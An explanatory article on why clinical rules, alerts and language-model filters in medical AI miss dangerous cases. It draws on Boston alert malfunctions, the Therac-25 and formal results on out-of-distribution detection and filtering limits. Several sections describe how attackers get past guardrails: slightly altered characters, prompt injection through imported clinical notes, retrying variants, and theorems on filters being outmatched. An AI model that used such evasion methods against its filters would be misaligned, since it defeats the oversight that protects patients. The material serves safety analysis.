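# How Unusual Inputs and Changed Patient Populations Get Past Clinical Rules and Output Filters in Medical AI

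## Clinical rules, filters and the inputs they are built for

Hospitals have long used software to check clinical decisions. The software compares prescriptions with dose limits, reminds doctors of overdue blood tests, or blocks drugs that are not on an approved list. As clinics adopt language models (programs that learn from large bodies of text and answer in ordinary language), developers are adding similar checks around them, along with filters that screen the models' inputs and outputs. "Guardrail" is a convenient term for all of these. All guardrails can miss dangerous cases, because their designers have to decide in advance what such cases look like. A dangerous case may look different because someone disguised it or because the patients, instruments or record systems have changed.

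### One rule, taken apart

Amiodarone is a drug for irregular heartbeat that can disrupt thyroid function. Of 1,306 Australian patients who started long-term treatment, 17.3% had no recorded thyroid test over the next 18 months, according to *Thyroid Monitoring and Amiodarone-Induced Thyroid Disease in Australian General Practice*. Among those with a recorded test, 18.1% developed an underactive thyroid and 7.3% an overactive one.

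Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston built a reminder to test thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) in patients taking amiodarone. According to Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, the reminder applies when a patient has been on amiodarone for at least one year and has had no TSH test within the last year. A clinical rule of this kind is a fixed instruction that acts when stated data meet a stated condition. HL7's *Arden Syntax 2.10 draft 2014 03 18* (2014), a draft standard for writing such rules, calls the four working parts of a rule evoke, data, logic and action.

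The event that triggers the Boston rule is a new user opening a chart or a change to the chart. The rule then reads its data, the medication list and the laboratory results. Its logic checks whether the patient has been on the drug for a year and has had no recent TSH test. If both conditions are true, the action is to display a line on the doctor's screen suggesting the test.

The data part is more fragile than it looks. The word "amiodarone" means nothing to a database. Someone at each hospital has to map the word to the code under which that hospital's system stores the drug, and HL7 leaves the phrasing of the mapping to the institution. (The Boston alert later stopped firing for newly treated patients because the drug's internal code changed and nobody updated the rule.)

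Missing data can keep a rule from firing or make it fire needlessly. In Arden Syntax, a value absent from the database is "null", meaning uncertain, and the action follows only when the logic concludes true. The standard gives the example of a test for potassium above 5.0. With no potassium result on file, the comparison is neither true nor false, so no alert appears, and the doctor's screen looks the same as it would for a patient with normal potassium. The amiodarone rule fires when a TSH result is missing, which produces a needless reminder for a patient who had the test at an outside laboratory. But it also needs a drug entry to fire, so there may be no reminder for a patient who gets amiodarone from another clinic.

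The rule's logic also includes a choice of threshold. The guidelines used in the Australian study recommend a thyroid test every six months. A Boston patient last tested nine months ago is overdue by those guidelines but does not meet the rule's condition.

Many hospital rules share the same structure. In *A Description and Functional Taxonomy of Rule-based Decision Support Content*, Wright, Goldberg and colleagues (2007) classified 181 rule types, covering 7,120 instances, from a large health network by trigger, input data, intervention and the choices offered to the user. The most common triggers were a newly entered order and a stored laboratory result, and the rules most often used laboratory results, the drug list and the hospital unit as inputs.

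### Hard stops, allowlists and filters

The amiodarone reminder is advisory, so the doctor can ignore it. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, reserve the term "hard stop" for alerts that either prevent an action or let the user go ahead only when a third party overrides the alert. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses the term more loosely, for any alert that a prescriber must answer before moving on. The strict sense is more useful for safety because a doctor can answer an alert without thinking about it, so "hard stop" here means a rule that the user cannot override in the ordinary workflow.

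*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a finding that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96% of drug safety alerts. Hard stops prevent overrides but can create other problems. The same review mentions a near hard stop that led to clinically important delays in treatment.

An allowlist permits only the items on a finite list and refuses everything else, including a new or misspelt drug. Ordinary alerts name dangerous items and let everything else through. Hospitals do something close to allowlisting when they remove an item from the ordering menu. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* calls this "restriction of choice" and links it to fewer laboratory tests and lower spending. An allowlist establishes only that a drug is permitted in general, so a separate check is needed to decide whether it suits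 the patient.

Language models bring two further guardrails. An input filter controls which messages and records reach the model, and an output filter checks the model's output and blocks it, changes it or adds a warning. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, propose an order for these checks, which their example of a discharge assistant can show. A doctor asks the assistant to draft discharge instructions and prepare changes to a patient's medication. The system first verifies who is asking and how often. An input filter then screens the request for known signs of manipulation, the model writes its draft, and an output filter checks the draft. If the model has also issued a command to another program, a separate check compares the command with the actions the assistant may take, in effect an allowlist. A clinician then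 approves or rejects the change before the medication list is updated. Goh and colleagues argue for this design but do not test it.

The older clinical rules work on coded fields, so they run late in this chain, once the draft has become a coded order with a drug, a dose and a route. Output filters work on the text itself. If the same model tells a patient in a chat window to double a dose, there is no order for the hospital's dose limit to check, and only the output filter can block the advice.

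### Misses and false alarms

A guardrail's miss rate is the share of dangerous cases it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it acts on. Clinicians notice a different figure, the share of alerts that turn out to be needless.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 orders are dangerous, and that a rule has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The rule catches 90 dangerous orders and misses 10, but it also fires on 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. About 85% of its alerts are therefore needless, even though its false alarm rate is only 5%.

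Override rates are a poor measure of false alarms, because a busy doctor may dismiss a correct alert. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports 38,409 alerts for very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021, of which prescribers overrode 88.2%. However, pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and made a recommendation in only 3.2% of those they reviewed, which suggests that most of those dismissals were reasonable.

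### Distribution shift

Error rates like these hold for the population in which they were measured. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. An "out-of-distribution input" is a single case unlike those in the original data, and it can occur even in an otherwise unchanged population.

The shift can be in the inputs. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. Its accuracy dropped suddenly when the data management software changed from CareVue to MetaVision. The new software recorded the same pulse and blood results slightly differently, and the model had depended on the old form.

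The frequency of the condition can change instead. Influenza is more common in winter, so a warning based on fever and cough will be right far more often in January than in July, even if every case of influenza looks the same all year. In the example above, if only 20 orders in 10,000 are dangerous and both error rates stay the same, the rule catches 18 of them and fires on 499 harmless orders, so about 97% of its alerts are needless.

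The relation between the input and the condition can also change, so that the same input points to a different condition. Troponin is a protein that leaks from injured heart muscle. Older tests for it were positive almost exclusively in heart attacks, but the newer high-sensitivity tests are positive in a variety of settings. A rule that treats any detectable troponin as a heart attack is therefore no longer sound when a hospital switches to the newer tests. Real changes seldom affect only this relation. The newer tests also changed how many patients have a detectable level. Finlayson and colleagues sort their cases by cause (technology, population, behaviour) rather than by statistical form.

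### Three ways past a guardrail

Sometimes a dangerous case never meets the rule's condition. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* (Basit, Baldwin and colleagues, 2018) describes an alert the team built for emergency nurses about to give oral medicine to a patient with a suspected stroke. Such patients may be unable to swallow safely, so the alert appears if nobody has checked whether they can. When the team ran it in the live system without showing it to anyone, it fired too rarely because its logic covered only scheduled oral medicines, and emergency staff often order them "as needed". An attacker can deliberately cause the same kind of failure. Small changes to the characters of a question, which a human reader might hardly notice, may get it past a filter that would have stopped the original.

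In other cases the input meets the condition but no longer means what the designers assumed. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions, some with needless alerts and some with missing ones. A common cause was that the rules counted drugs given by routes that do not carry them to the rest of the body. For example, if a rule recommends a drug unless the patient already takes it, a skin cream containing the drug would meet the "already takes it" condition and block the recommendation. Prompt injection, in which a language model treats text placed in its input as an instruction or as trusted evidence, can work similarly. When the text is inside an imported clinical note, the input filter may admit it because the note is a real clinical note.

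Finally, a case may take a path on which nobody applies the rule. The swallowing alert runs only in emergency departments, and only when a nurse scans the medicine's barcode. Once a clinician has decided that a patient may take medicines by mouth, the alert stays off for 24 hours. These limits spare nurses many pointless interruptions, but the alert does nothing for a stroke patient on an ordinary ward, or for one who gets worse within the 24 hours. Likewise, nobody applies the dose limit when a patient gets dosing advice in a chat window.

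This distinction affects which repair will work. Basit and colleagues fixed the missed orders by widening the rule's condition to include as-needed medicines, but no wider condition would have helped the patient on the ward.

### Attackers and innocent change

An adversarial input is one that somebody has shaped to make a system err. For a guardrail, it has much in common with an ordinary patient from a changed population. In both cases, the features that the guardrail checks no longer track the danger they stood for, and the guardrail has no information about anyone's intentions.

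A change in patient population happens regardless of where a rule is weak. It affects whole groups of patients, often for months, and some of the damage may show up in the statistics. An attacker searches for the weak places, so a filter's miss rate on ordinary traffic is a fair guide to how it will handle such traffic but a poor guide to how it will handle attacks. Suppose a filter misses 1% of dangerous messages. If a hundred ordinary users each send one, about one message gets through. If one attacker sends a hundred variants of the same message, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The attacker can then send the successful variant again, and the miss rate for that message may be close to 100%.

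Developers who adjust a rule for a new blood test can also expect the change to work until the next new test, but attackers adapt to repairs. Goh and colleagues recommend training models on examples of attacks but concede that nobody can anticipate all of them.

A change in what people record can make a prediction model go wrong even if nobody had the model in mind. Finlayson and colleagues report that after the US Medicare agency introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight, while recorded mortality among sepsis patients fell. Payment had changed what people wrote in the record.

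### What each kind of evidence can show

Incident reports are most useful for explaining how a failure happened. Wright and colleagues used source code, logs and backup tapes to trace the Boston failures in detail. However, such reports do not show how often failures occur, and they over-represent failures that people notice. Users soon reported a large number of wrong alerts, whereas the missing amiodarone reminders were discovered by chance during a demonstration.

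Hospital studies use real cases and can provide counts, as the study of interaction alerts did, but they can't get the miss rate from alert logs alone. The logs omit alerts that should have fired but didn't, so someone has to establish separately which patients were in danger.

In an experiment, researchers choose the inputs and know the right answers, so they can calculate both the false positive and false negative rates. They can also change the wording of a question while keeping the medical facts the same. But their mix of cases differs from a hospital's, and they test only the attacks they thought of.

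A field pilot tests the whole chain on real patients, including paths the designers did not anticipate. The silent run of the swallowing alert was in effect a small pilot, and it found a gap that earlier tests had missed. Pilots tend to be small, so they provide limited evidence about rare harm. If 300 cases pass without a serious error, the upper 95% confidence bound on the true rate is still about 1%. When a clinician checks every case before anything happens to the patient, the outcomes reflect the combined performance of the software and the clinician.

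## Why a fixed set of rules misses some inputs: the theory

### MYCIN and the cholera patient

MYCIN, a 1970s research program, advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. The Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy used it in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) to explain why rule-based programs fail on cases their designers did not have in mind.

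Physicians using MYCIN answered its questions about suspected bacteria, sites of infection, symptoms and laboratory results in single words or standard phrases. Each of its rules had a pattern and an action, much like the logic and action of the amiodarone reminder. When the pattern matched the facts on file, the program carried out the action, and a series of these matches led to a recommended course of antibiotics. Within its intended scope, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease.

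If the user reported cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, however, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy accepted that this would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, part of the same lecture, he explains that the damaged intestines lose fluid while the drug is working, and that this loss is likely to be fatal. The program had variables for bacteria, tests and antibiotics, but none for illness or death. Every rule worked as written, but the rules went straight from facts about the patient to a treatment without predicting how the patient would fare.

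MYCIN handled unknown bacteria more safely. Scientists came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and a user who entered the new organism got the reply "unrecognized response". That user knew at once to look elsewhere, whereas the answer for the cholera patient had the same form as every sound answer. McCarthy called such programs "brittle", meaning they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually don't recognise their own limitations.

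McCarthy did not conclude that MYCIN was dangerous, since a physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment too. In the discussion at the end of *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of the lecture, an audience member argued that at least two of the three parties (program, physician and patient) need common sense for the patient to be safe. McCarthy replied that in MYCIN's case the physician had to supply it, and that it was unclear whether the program also needed it. A patient who consults a chatbot alone has no physician to supply that common sense.

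### Exceptions nobody listed

Another rule could add fluids to the treatment of cholera, but that rule would have exceptions of its own. McCarthy (1980), in *Circumscription*, had already named this difficulty the qualification problem. Fully stating the conditions under which an action succeeds takes an impractical number of qualifications. For example, to cross a river in a rowboat, one needs oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. Adding more conditions makes the rule almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of another.

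His example is an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, a section of the same paper, a solver proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. When the questioner rules out bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse. The questioner then gives the intended answer, and the solver objects that the boat might leak. When the questioner rules out leaks, the solver objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

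The same objections apply to drug rules. Tetracycline with fluids is reasonable advice for cholera unless the strain is resistant to the drug or the patient is pregnant, is a small child, or vomits up every dose.

McCarthy doesn't prove that the list of exceptions is endless, and a small enough system does have a complete list. If a program has ten yes-or-no fields, a committee could decide the right action for each of the 1,024 combinations. But the rules can't account for facts that no field records. If none of the ten fields records pregnancy, a pregnant patient and one who isn't pregnant can have the same ten answers, and the program will then choose the same action for both, no matter how many rules over those fields are added.

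McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is a formal way of assuming that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts. If nothing on file implies that the oars are missing, the program treats the boat as usable, and if someone later reports a leak, it withdraws that conclusion. Programmers can also add exceptions, and exceptions to those exceptions, without rewriting existing statements. This makes rules easier to maintain but doesn't supply the missing facts. McCarthy cautioned that circumscription yields safe inferences only in puzzles, where everyone agrees that nothing unmentioned exists, and that in real life it yields conjectures. A hospital rule that allows an order because no allergy is recorded relies on the same kind of conjecture.

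McCarthy doubted that probabilities would do better, because people usually don't think of the bridge or the sea monster at all and so can't assign them probabilities. The same doubt applies to any calculation of a guardrail's detection rate, which is exact only for the types of input that somebody has named.

### How the mix of cases sets the detection rate

Suppose a dose rule checks two types of dangerous order. Type A is an overdose of tablets, and the rule catches 95% of these. Type B is an overdose of a liquid medicine, where the software must calculate the dose from volume and concentration, and the rule catches only 40%.

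The rule's detection rate (1 minus its miss rate) is the chance that it catches a dangerous order. Every dangerous order in the example belongs to exactly one type, so this chance is an average of the two rates, weighted by how common each type is:

detection rate = (share of A × rate on A) + (share of B × rate on B)

If 90% of dangerous orders are type A, the rule catches 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895, or 89.5% of them. Suppose the hospital then opens a children's ward, where liquid medicines are common, and type A falls to half of dangerous orders. The same rule now catches 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.675, or 67.5%. Out of every 1,000 dangerous orders, it misses 325 instead of 105.

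The same reasoning works for any number of types. If type i makes up a share wᵢ of the dangerous inputs and the guardrail catches a fraction dᵢ of it, the detection rate is w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ, where the shares add up to 1. This rate always lies between the lowest and highest of the individual rates. A shift in the patient population changes the shares and moves the detection rate within that range. An attacker who can choose the type uses only the one the guardrail catches least often, which lowers the detection rate in the example to 40%, whatever the mix among ordinary patients.

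This matters when developers choose what to repair. Suppose they have time to raise either the rate on type A from 95% to 99% or the rate on type B from 40% to 70%.

| Detection rate | 90% A, 10% B | 50% A, 50% B | Attacker chooses the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 89.5% | 67.5% | 40% |
| Better on type A | 93.1% | 69.5% | 40% |
| Better on type B | 92.5% | 82.5% | 70% |

The work on type A looks slightly better on the hospital's current mix, but it barely helps the hospital after the shift and doesn't help against the attacker.

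Tests also give the least precise estimate for the type of order where the rule is weakest. If a team tests the original rule on 200 dangerous orders in today's mix, only 20 are type B. If the rule catches 8 of those, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate on type B runs from about 20% to a little over 60%. The team then has a fairly precise estimate of the overall catch rate but a very imprecise one for type B, which is the rate an attacker cares about.

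The example also takes the rates within each type as fixed, and that can fail in two ways. After a change like the switch to newer troponin tests, the rule's rate on an existing type may drop along with any change in the mix. And the 40% is itself an average over many kinds of liquid order. An attacker who finds the ones that always get through does better than 40% suggests. On the other hand, attackers can't always choose freely. Someone who can only alter the text of an imported note has no say over whether the doctor orders tablets or a liquid. (The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction, a method for flagging uncertain answers, is an average over a mix of cases too.)

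### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A hospital could try to protect itself against unnamed types with a detector that flags any input unlike the training data and passes it to a clinician. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examine when a program can learn to do this. In their set-up, the training data contain only familiar cases, but the inputs in use mix familiar and unfamiliar ones in unknown proportions. The detector's error is again a weighted average, (1 − α) times its error on familiar inputs plus α times its error on unfamiliar ones. A good detector must do well for every value of α.

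Fang and colleagues call detection "learnable" if some training method, given enough training data, gets arbitrarily close on average to the lowest error its class of models allows. The same method must do this for every pairing of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration. They prove that if all pairings are allowed, detection is not learnable for any class of models that can draw the line between familiar and unfamiliar in more than one way.

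The main obstacle is that familiar and new conditions can produce the same input. Fever and cough, for example, may come from influenza, which is in the training data, or from a new virus, which is not. The best boundary between the two then depends on how common the new virus is, and the training data contain no information about that.

Some of the theorems are more encouraging. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, large enough versions of the standard neural-network detectors that Fang and colleagues study can learn to tell them apart if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The models must be very flexible, though. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that, when there is a single familiar class, the set of models has to include almost every possible way of dividing up the inputs. Detection is also learnable, under suitable conditions,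 when every unfamiliar input lies at least a fixed distance from all the familiar ones. A photograph of a foot sent to a chest X-ray program is probably an easy case of this kind. A chest X-ray of a rare pneumonia is much closer to the training data, and Fang and colleagues leave the theory of such close cases open. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, object that this theory is "highly pessimistic" about a technique that works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, which roughly requires one amount of training data to be enough in every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount can depend on the case. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement. This improves the theory,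 but a hospital that doesn't know which case it is in would not know when it had collected enough data.

### Filters that do less computation than the model

Fang and colleagues consider a detector that has no examples of what it has to detect. Even with plenty of examples of attacks, a filter can still face a limit because it usually has far less computing power than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about this gap in computing power.

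The theorem has three assumptions. Innocent messages must vary widely, the input filter must run significantly faster than the model, and "time-lock puzzles" must exist. These are puzzles that anyone can set quickly but nobody can solve without a certain amount of computation. Cryptographers have concrete candidates, but the security of these candidates rests on unproven assumptions. If all three assumptions of the theorem hold, then for some language model there is a source of adversarial messages that lead it to produce harmful outputs and that the filter cannot distinguish from innocent ones.

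Ball and colleagues' theorem about output filters applies even to a filter that runs for longer than the model. For any model, there is a second model with a similar running time, and a measure of harm, such that the second model's outputs are harmful by that measure and no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that neither the model nor the filter has access to the measure, which can stand for consequences that appear only long afterwards. Ball and colleagues concede that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Software with a drug's dose limits can easily recognise a tenfold overdose in a discharge letter, but it may not easily recognise the slow harm from a subtly poor treatment plan.

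The theorems establish that some models defeat every such filter. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof may be contrived, but they argue that weaknesses that looked artificial have led to real losses before, such as the theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. The revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), adds that filters normally have less computing power than the models they guard. Its example is Llama Guard 4, a filter model with about 12 billion parameters, which is far smaller than models such as GPT-5. Larger filters would be slow and expensive.

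Ball and colleagues conclude from these results that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. This is correct if safety means a guarantee that holds for every possible model. It does not show that a particular filter will miss many attacks on a particular hospital's model, which only a test can settle. The input-filter theorem also does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model, though running one would take more computation than running a weaker filter.

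### Judging what a text means

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter could judge every text correctly, however much time and computing power it had. They distinguish filters that judge meaning (does this text explain how to commit a crime?) from filters that judge form (does it contain a word on this list?). Their two main theorems concern filters that judge meaning.

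One relevant result is Rice's theorem, published in 1953. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Language models read and write programs, so no filter can always determine whether a program in a model's input or output behaves acceptably. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real machines, but they cite virus detection as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice. The theorem also applies only to programs, not to clinical text such as discharge letters.

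Their other theorem does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible way a user asks for, and that a rewritten answer is impermissible if the user can turn it back into an impermissible one. The filter receives only the output, without information about which rewritings the user can reverse. Any harmless-looking text might therefore be a rewritten impermissible answer, so the only consistent policies are to block everything or nothing.

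These are strong assumptions. Models make mistakes when they follow complicated instructions, and the theorem does not cover a filter that also receives the user's request. The theorem also assumes that the user is trying to get around the filter. A frightened patient who describes chest pain in unusual words is not doing that, so the theorem applies to deliberate misuse and says little about changed patient populations. Finally, as Glukhov and colleagues note, whoever receives the rewritten text must know how to reverse it. An ordering system that accepts only standard drug codes has no means of doing so.

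### What a check against a list can settle

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some procedure always finishes with the right answer. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, give the example of whether the parentheses in a string are balanced. Whether a drug code is on an allowlist is also decidable, because the software can compare the code with each entry and then stop.

The limits on judging free text therefore do not apply to this check. The software does not have to predict a program's behaviour or recover a hidden meaning. Ball and colleagues' input-filter theorem requires a wide variety of innocent messages, and a field that can hold one of 200 codes has very little variety. Fang and colleagues' positive results include finite sets of inputs, although a lookup needs no learning.

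Glukhov and colleagues recommend something similar for language models: restricting the model to a short list of approved templates, so that people can check every template in advance. They accept that this makes the model much less useful, and that a lookup table could replace it if both inputs and outputs come from fixed lists. The loss of usefulness may be acceptable for a narrow task, and Utah's prescription pilot relies on a drug list of this sort.

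Items that are each permitted can still be harmful in combination, a problem that Glukhov and colleagues raise for filters in general. A list of 200 drugs contains 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 sets of three. A pharmacist can review the list, and an interaction table can cover many of the pairs, but nobody will review every set of three by hand.

The check also depends on correct patient data. Suppose a rule caps a drug at 10 mg per kilogram of body weight, so the cap for a 70 kg patient is 700 mg. If someone enters the weight in pounds, as 154, the software calculates a cap of 1,540 mg. It will then pass twice the safe dose, even though the comparison is decidable and the software performs it correctly.

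The drug code also has to be right. If a language model chooses the code, it has to interpret free text before the allowlist check, which is difficult. For example, if a patient asks a chatbot to renew "my water pill" and the model selects the wrong diuretic, the allowlist will still pass it if that drug is on the list.

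## Incident reports: rules that failed and why

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six cancer patients in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and government records. Two faults in the machine's software, an ordinary program with fixed rules, show how a check can let a dangerous treatment through even when no component breaks.

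### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with an electron beam. For deeper ones, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path, so the beam's strength had to match the turntable's position. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks (devices that block a machine until it is in a safe state) guarded against a mismatch. On the Therac-25, the Canadian manufacturer, AECL, relied mostly on software to prevent one. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them.

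The software relied on the operator finishing a prescription before the machine began to set itself up. On 21 March 1986, at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program checked for edits only during the first part of that time. It therefore kept the beam settings for X-rays, while another part of the program moved the turntable to the position for electrons. The software apparently did not check that the beam settings matched the turntable position. The screen displayed the corrected prescription and the message "beam ready".

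When the operator turned on the beam, the machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the one she had requested. She pressed the key to proceed because the machine often paused and this had only ever been an inconvenience. The doctor had prescribed 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), but later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months later.

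AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. The centre started using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died of the overdose within three weeks.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, and they found that the overdose occurred only when someone edited the prescription quickly. Hager needed practice before he could trigger it at will. An AECL engineer who tried the next day failed until Hager explained that he had to type faster. The centre had used the machine for two years and treated more than 500 patients before the first accident. Testers who typed at a careful pace could have run it for just as long without seeing the fault.

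The Therac-20 had the same programming error. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, noticed that his machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it, and traced the problem to their unusual ways of editing. The error was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. Leveson and Turner conclude that looking for individual bugs is not the way to make such a system safe, and that the basic mistake was building a machine that relied on software for safety.

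The last of the six accidents, at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State, had a different cause. While the machine was being prepared, the program ran a set-up routine several hundred times, and each run added one to a counter. The program checked the turntable's position only if the counter was above zero. The counter could not go higher than 255, so on every 256th run it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. On 17 January 1987 the operator gave the "set" command at exactly that moment, with the turntable still in the position for aligning the patient under a light. The prescribed total was 86 rads, but the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000. AECL fixed the fault by setting the counter to a fixed value above zero on every run.

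At Tyler the program used an outdated entry, while at Yakima it had a suitable check but did not run it. Fixing the editing fault at Tyler would not have fixed the counter at Yakima.

Yakima had already had one unexplained injury, in December 1985, when a woman treated there developed striped burns on her hip. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, that July, AECL had suspected a faulty switch. It could not reproduce the fault, but it modified the machines and claimed that they were now safer by at least five orders of magnitude. The Yakima staff had read this claim and did not believe that the machine could have overdosed the woman. AECL wrote that no malfunction could have caused the damage and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital put the injury down to "cause unknown" and reconsidered only after the second overdose there, about a year later.

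The final corrections to the Therac-25, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 1987, included hardware safeguards that worked independently of the software. But in *The Therac-25*, written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson says that where hardware backups are still used, software often controls them.

### Four alerts in Boston

Doctors usually have no sign that a reminder is missing, whereas the Therac-25 patients had burns that somebody could investigate. Of the four malfunctions that Wright and colleagues investigated at Brigham and Women's Hospital, two stopped reminders from appearing and two flooded doctors with needless alerts. To estimate the size of each malfunction, the team fitted a linear model to the alert's normal daily counts, allowing for growth over time and for quieter weekends. They then compared the model's prediction with the number of alerts the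 system displayed.

| Alert | How long it malfunctioned | Estimated effect | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 alerts missing | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing | From graphs of past alerts |
| All reminders, after a software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Users complained at once |
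| Antiplatelet drugs for heart disease | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users complained almost at once |

The amiodarone reminder failed for new patients after the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099 in November 2009. Patients already on the drug kept the old code in their records, so their reminders continued. The rule applied only to patients who had taken the drug for at least a year, so the fault had no visible effect for the first year. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as some patients with the old code stopped the drug and new patients started it. Once the team had found the cause, the repair took a day.

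That discovery led the team to graph the daily counts of all 201 active alerts in the system. Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children, and the hospital had a separate reminder for each age. The graphs showed that the reminder for two-year-olds had slowed abruptly in 2009, stopped, and started again in 2011, while those for children aged one, three and four had continued normally.

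The rule failed because somebody, apparently by accident, had added conditions on the patient's sex and smoking status without saying which values should count. The system treated a condition with no values as false, so the rule could not fire for any child. Somebody later removed both conditions. Neither change appeared in the log that staff kept by hand, which had no entry for this rule since 2006. An automatic log had recorded some edits, but a fault in that log made their order and dates impossible to recover, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to see what the rule had looked like. Wright and colleagues suspect that an engineer meant to edit a different rule. If so, the engineer would have tested that other rule, and nobody would have had a reason to test this one.

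After a supposedly harmless software upgrade, the system began to display reminders that could not apply to the patient. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy, for example, showed reminders for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol screening. The upgrade had included a code cleanup meant to keep variables with the same name in different parts of the program from interfering with one another.

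The antiplatelet alert suggested a drug such as aspirin for patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking an antiplatelet drug. It relied on an external program to identify which drugs belonged to that class. After a restart, a database problem caused the program to return no drugs for the class. The alert then fired for every patient with the disease, including those already on aspirin. Users complained almost immediately, but the teams responsible needed several weeks to find the cause.

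An empty list can also suppress alerts. If a rule warns doctors against adding a second drug for patients who already take an antiplatelet drug, an empty antiplatelet class would stop the warnings, because no patient would appear to be taking one. Users would then see no unwanted alerts to report. In the four Boston cases, the faults that caused extra alerts lasted for days or weeks, and the faults that suppressed alerts lasted for more than two years. Four cases are too few to establish a general pattern, but suppressed alerts could last longer elsewhere for the same reason, since users are less likely to notice a missing alert than an extra one.

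Even when a malfunction produced extra alerts, the people who could repair it did not always hear about it. Wright and colleagues were surprised to find that doctors and nurses often knew about malfunctions that software developers and patient-safety leaders were mostly unaware of.

### Other hospitals

To find out whether Boston was unusual, the team surveyed the mailing list of a professional association for chief medical information officers, the physicians responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 people who replied, 27 said their organisation had experienced at least one malfunction, and 11 reported four or more a year. Eighteen had seen malfunctions after upgrading their record software, and 18 had seen them after a change to codes or data fields. Twelve mentioned rules that somebody had switched on or off by mistake.

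Twenty-four of the respondents had learned of malfunctions from user reports. Only nine had found any through ongoing testing, and six through alert performance reports. None was totally confident that their organisation's procedures would catch every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were not very or not at all confident.

These figures do not show that 93% of American hospitals have had such malfunctions. Wright and colleagues describe the sample as unrepresentative, and people who have had trouble with their alerts may be more likely to answer a survey about it. Respondents also reported only the malfunctions they knew of. The survey does make it unlikely that Boston's problems came from its home-made record system, since nearly all the mailing-list members whose systems the team could identify used commercial ones.

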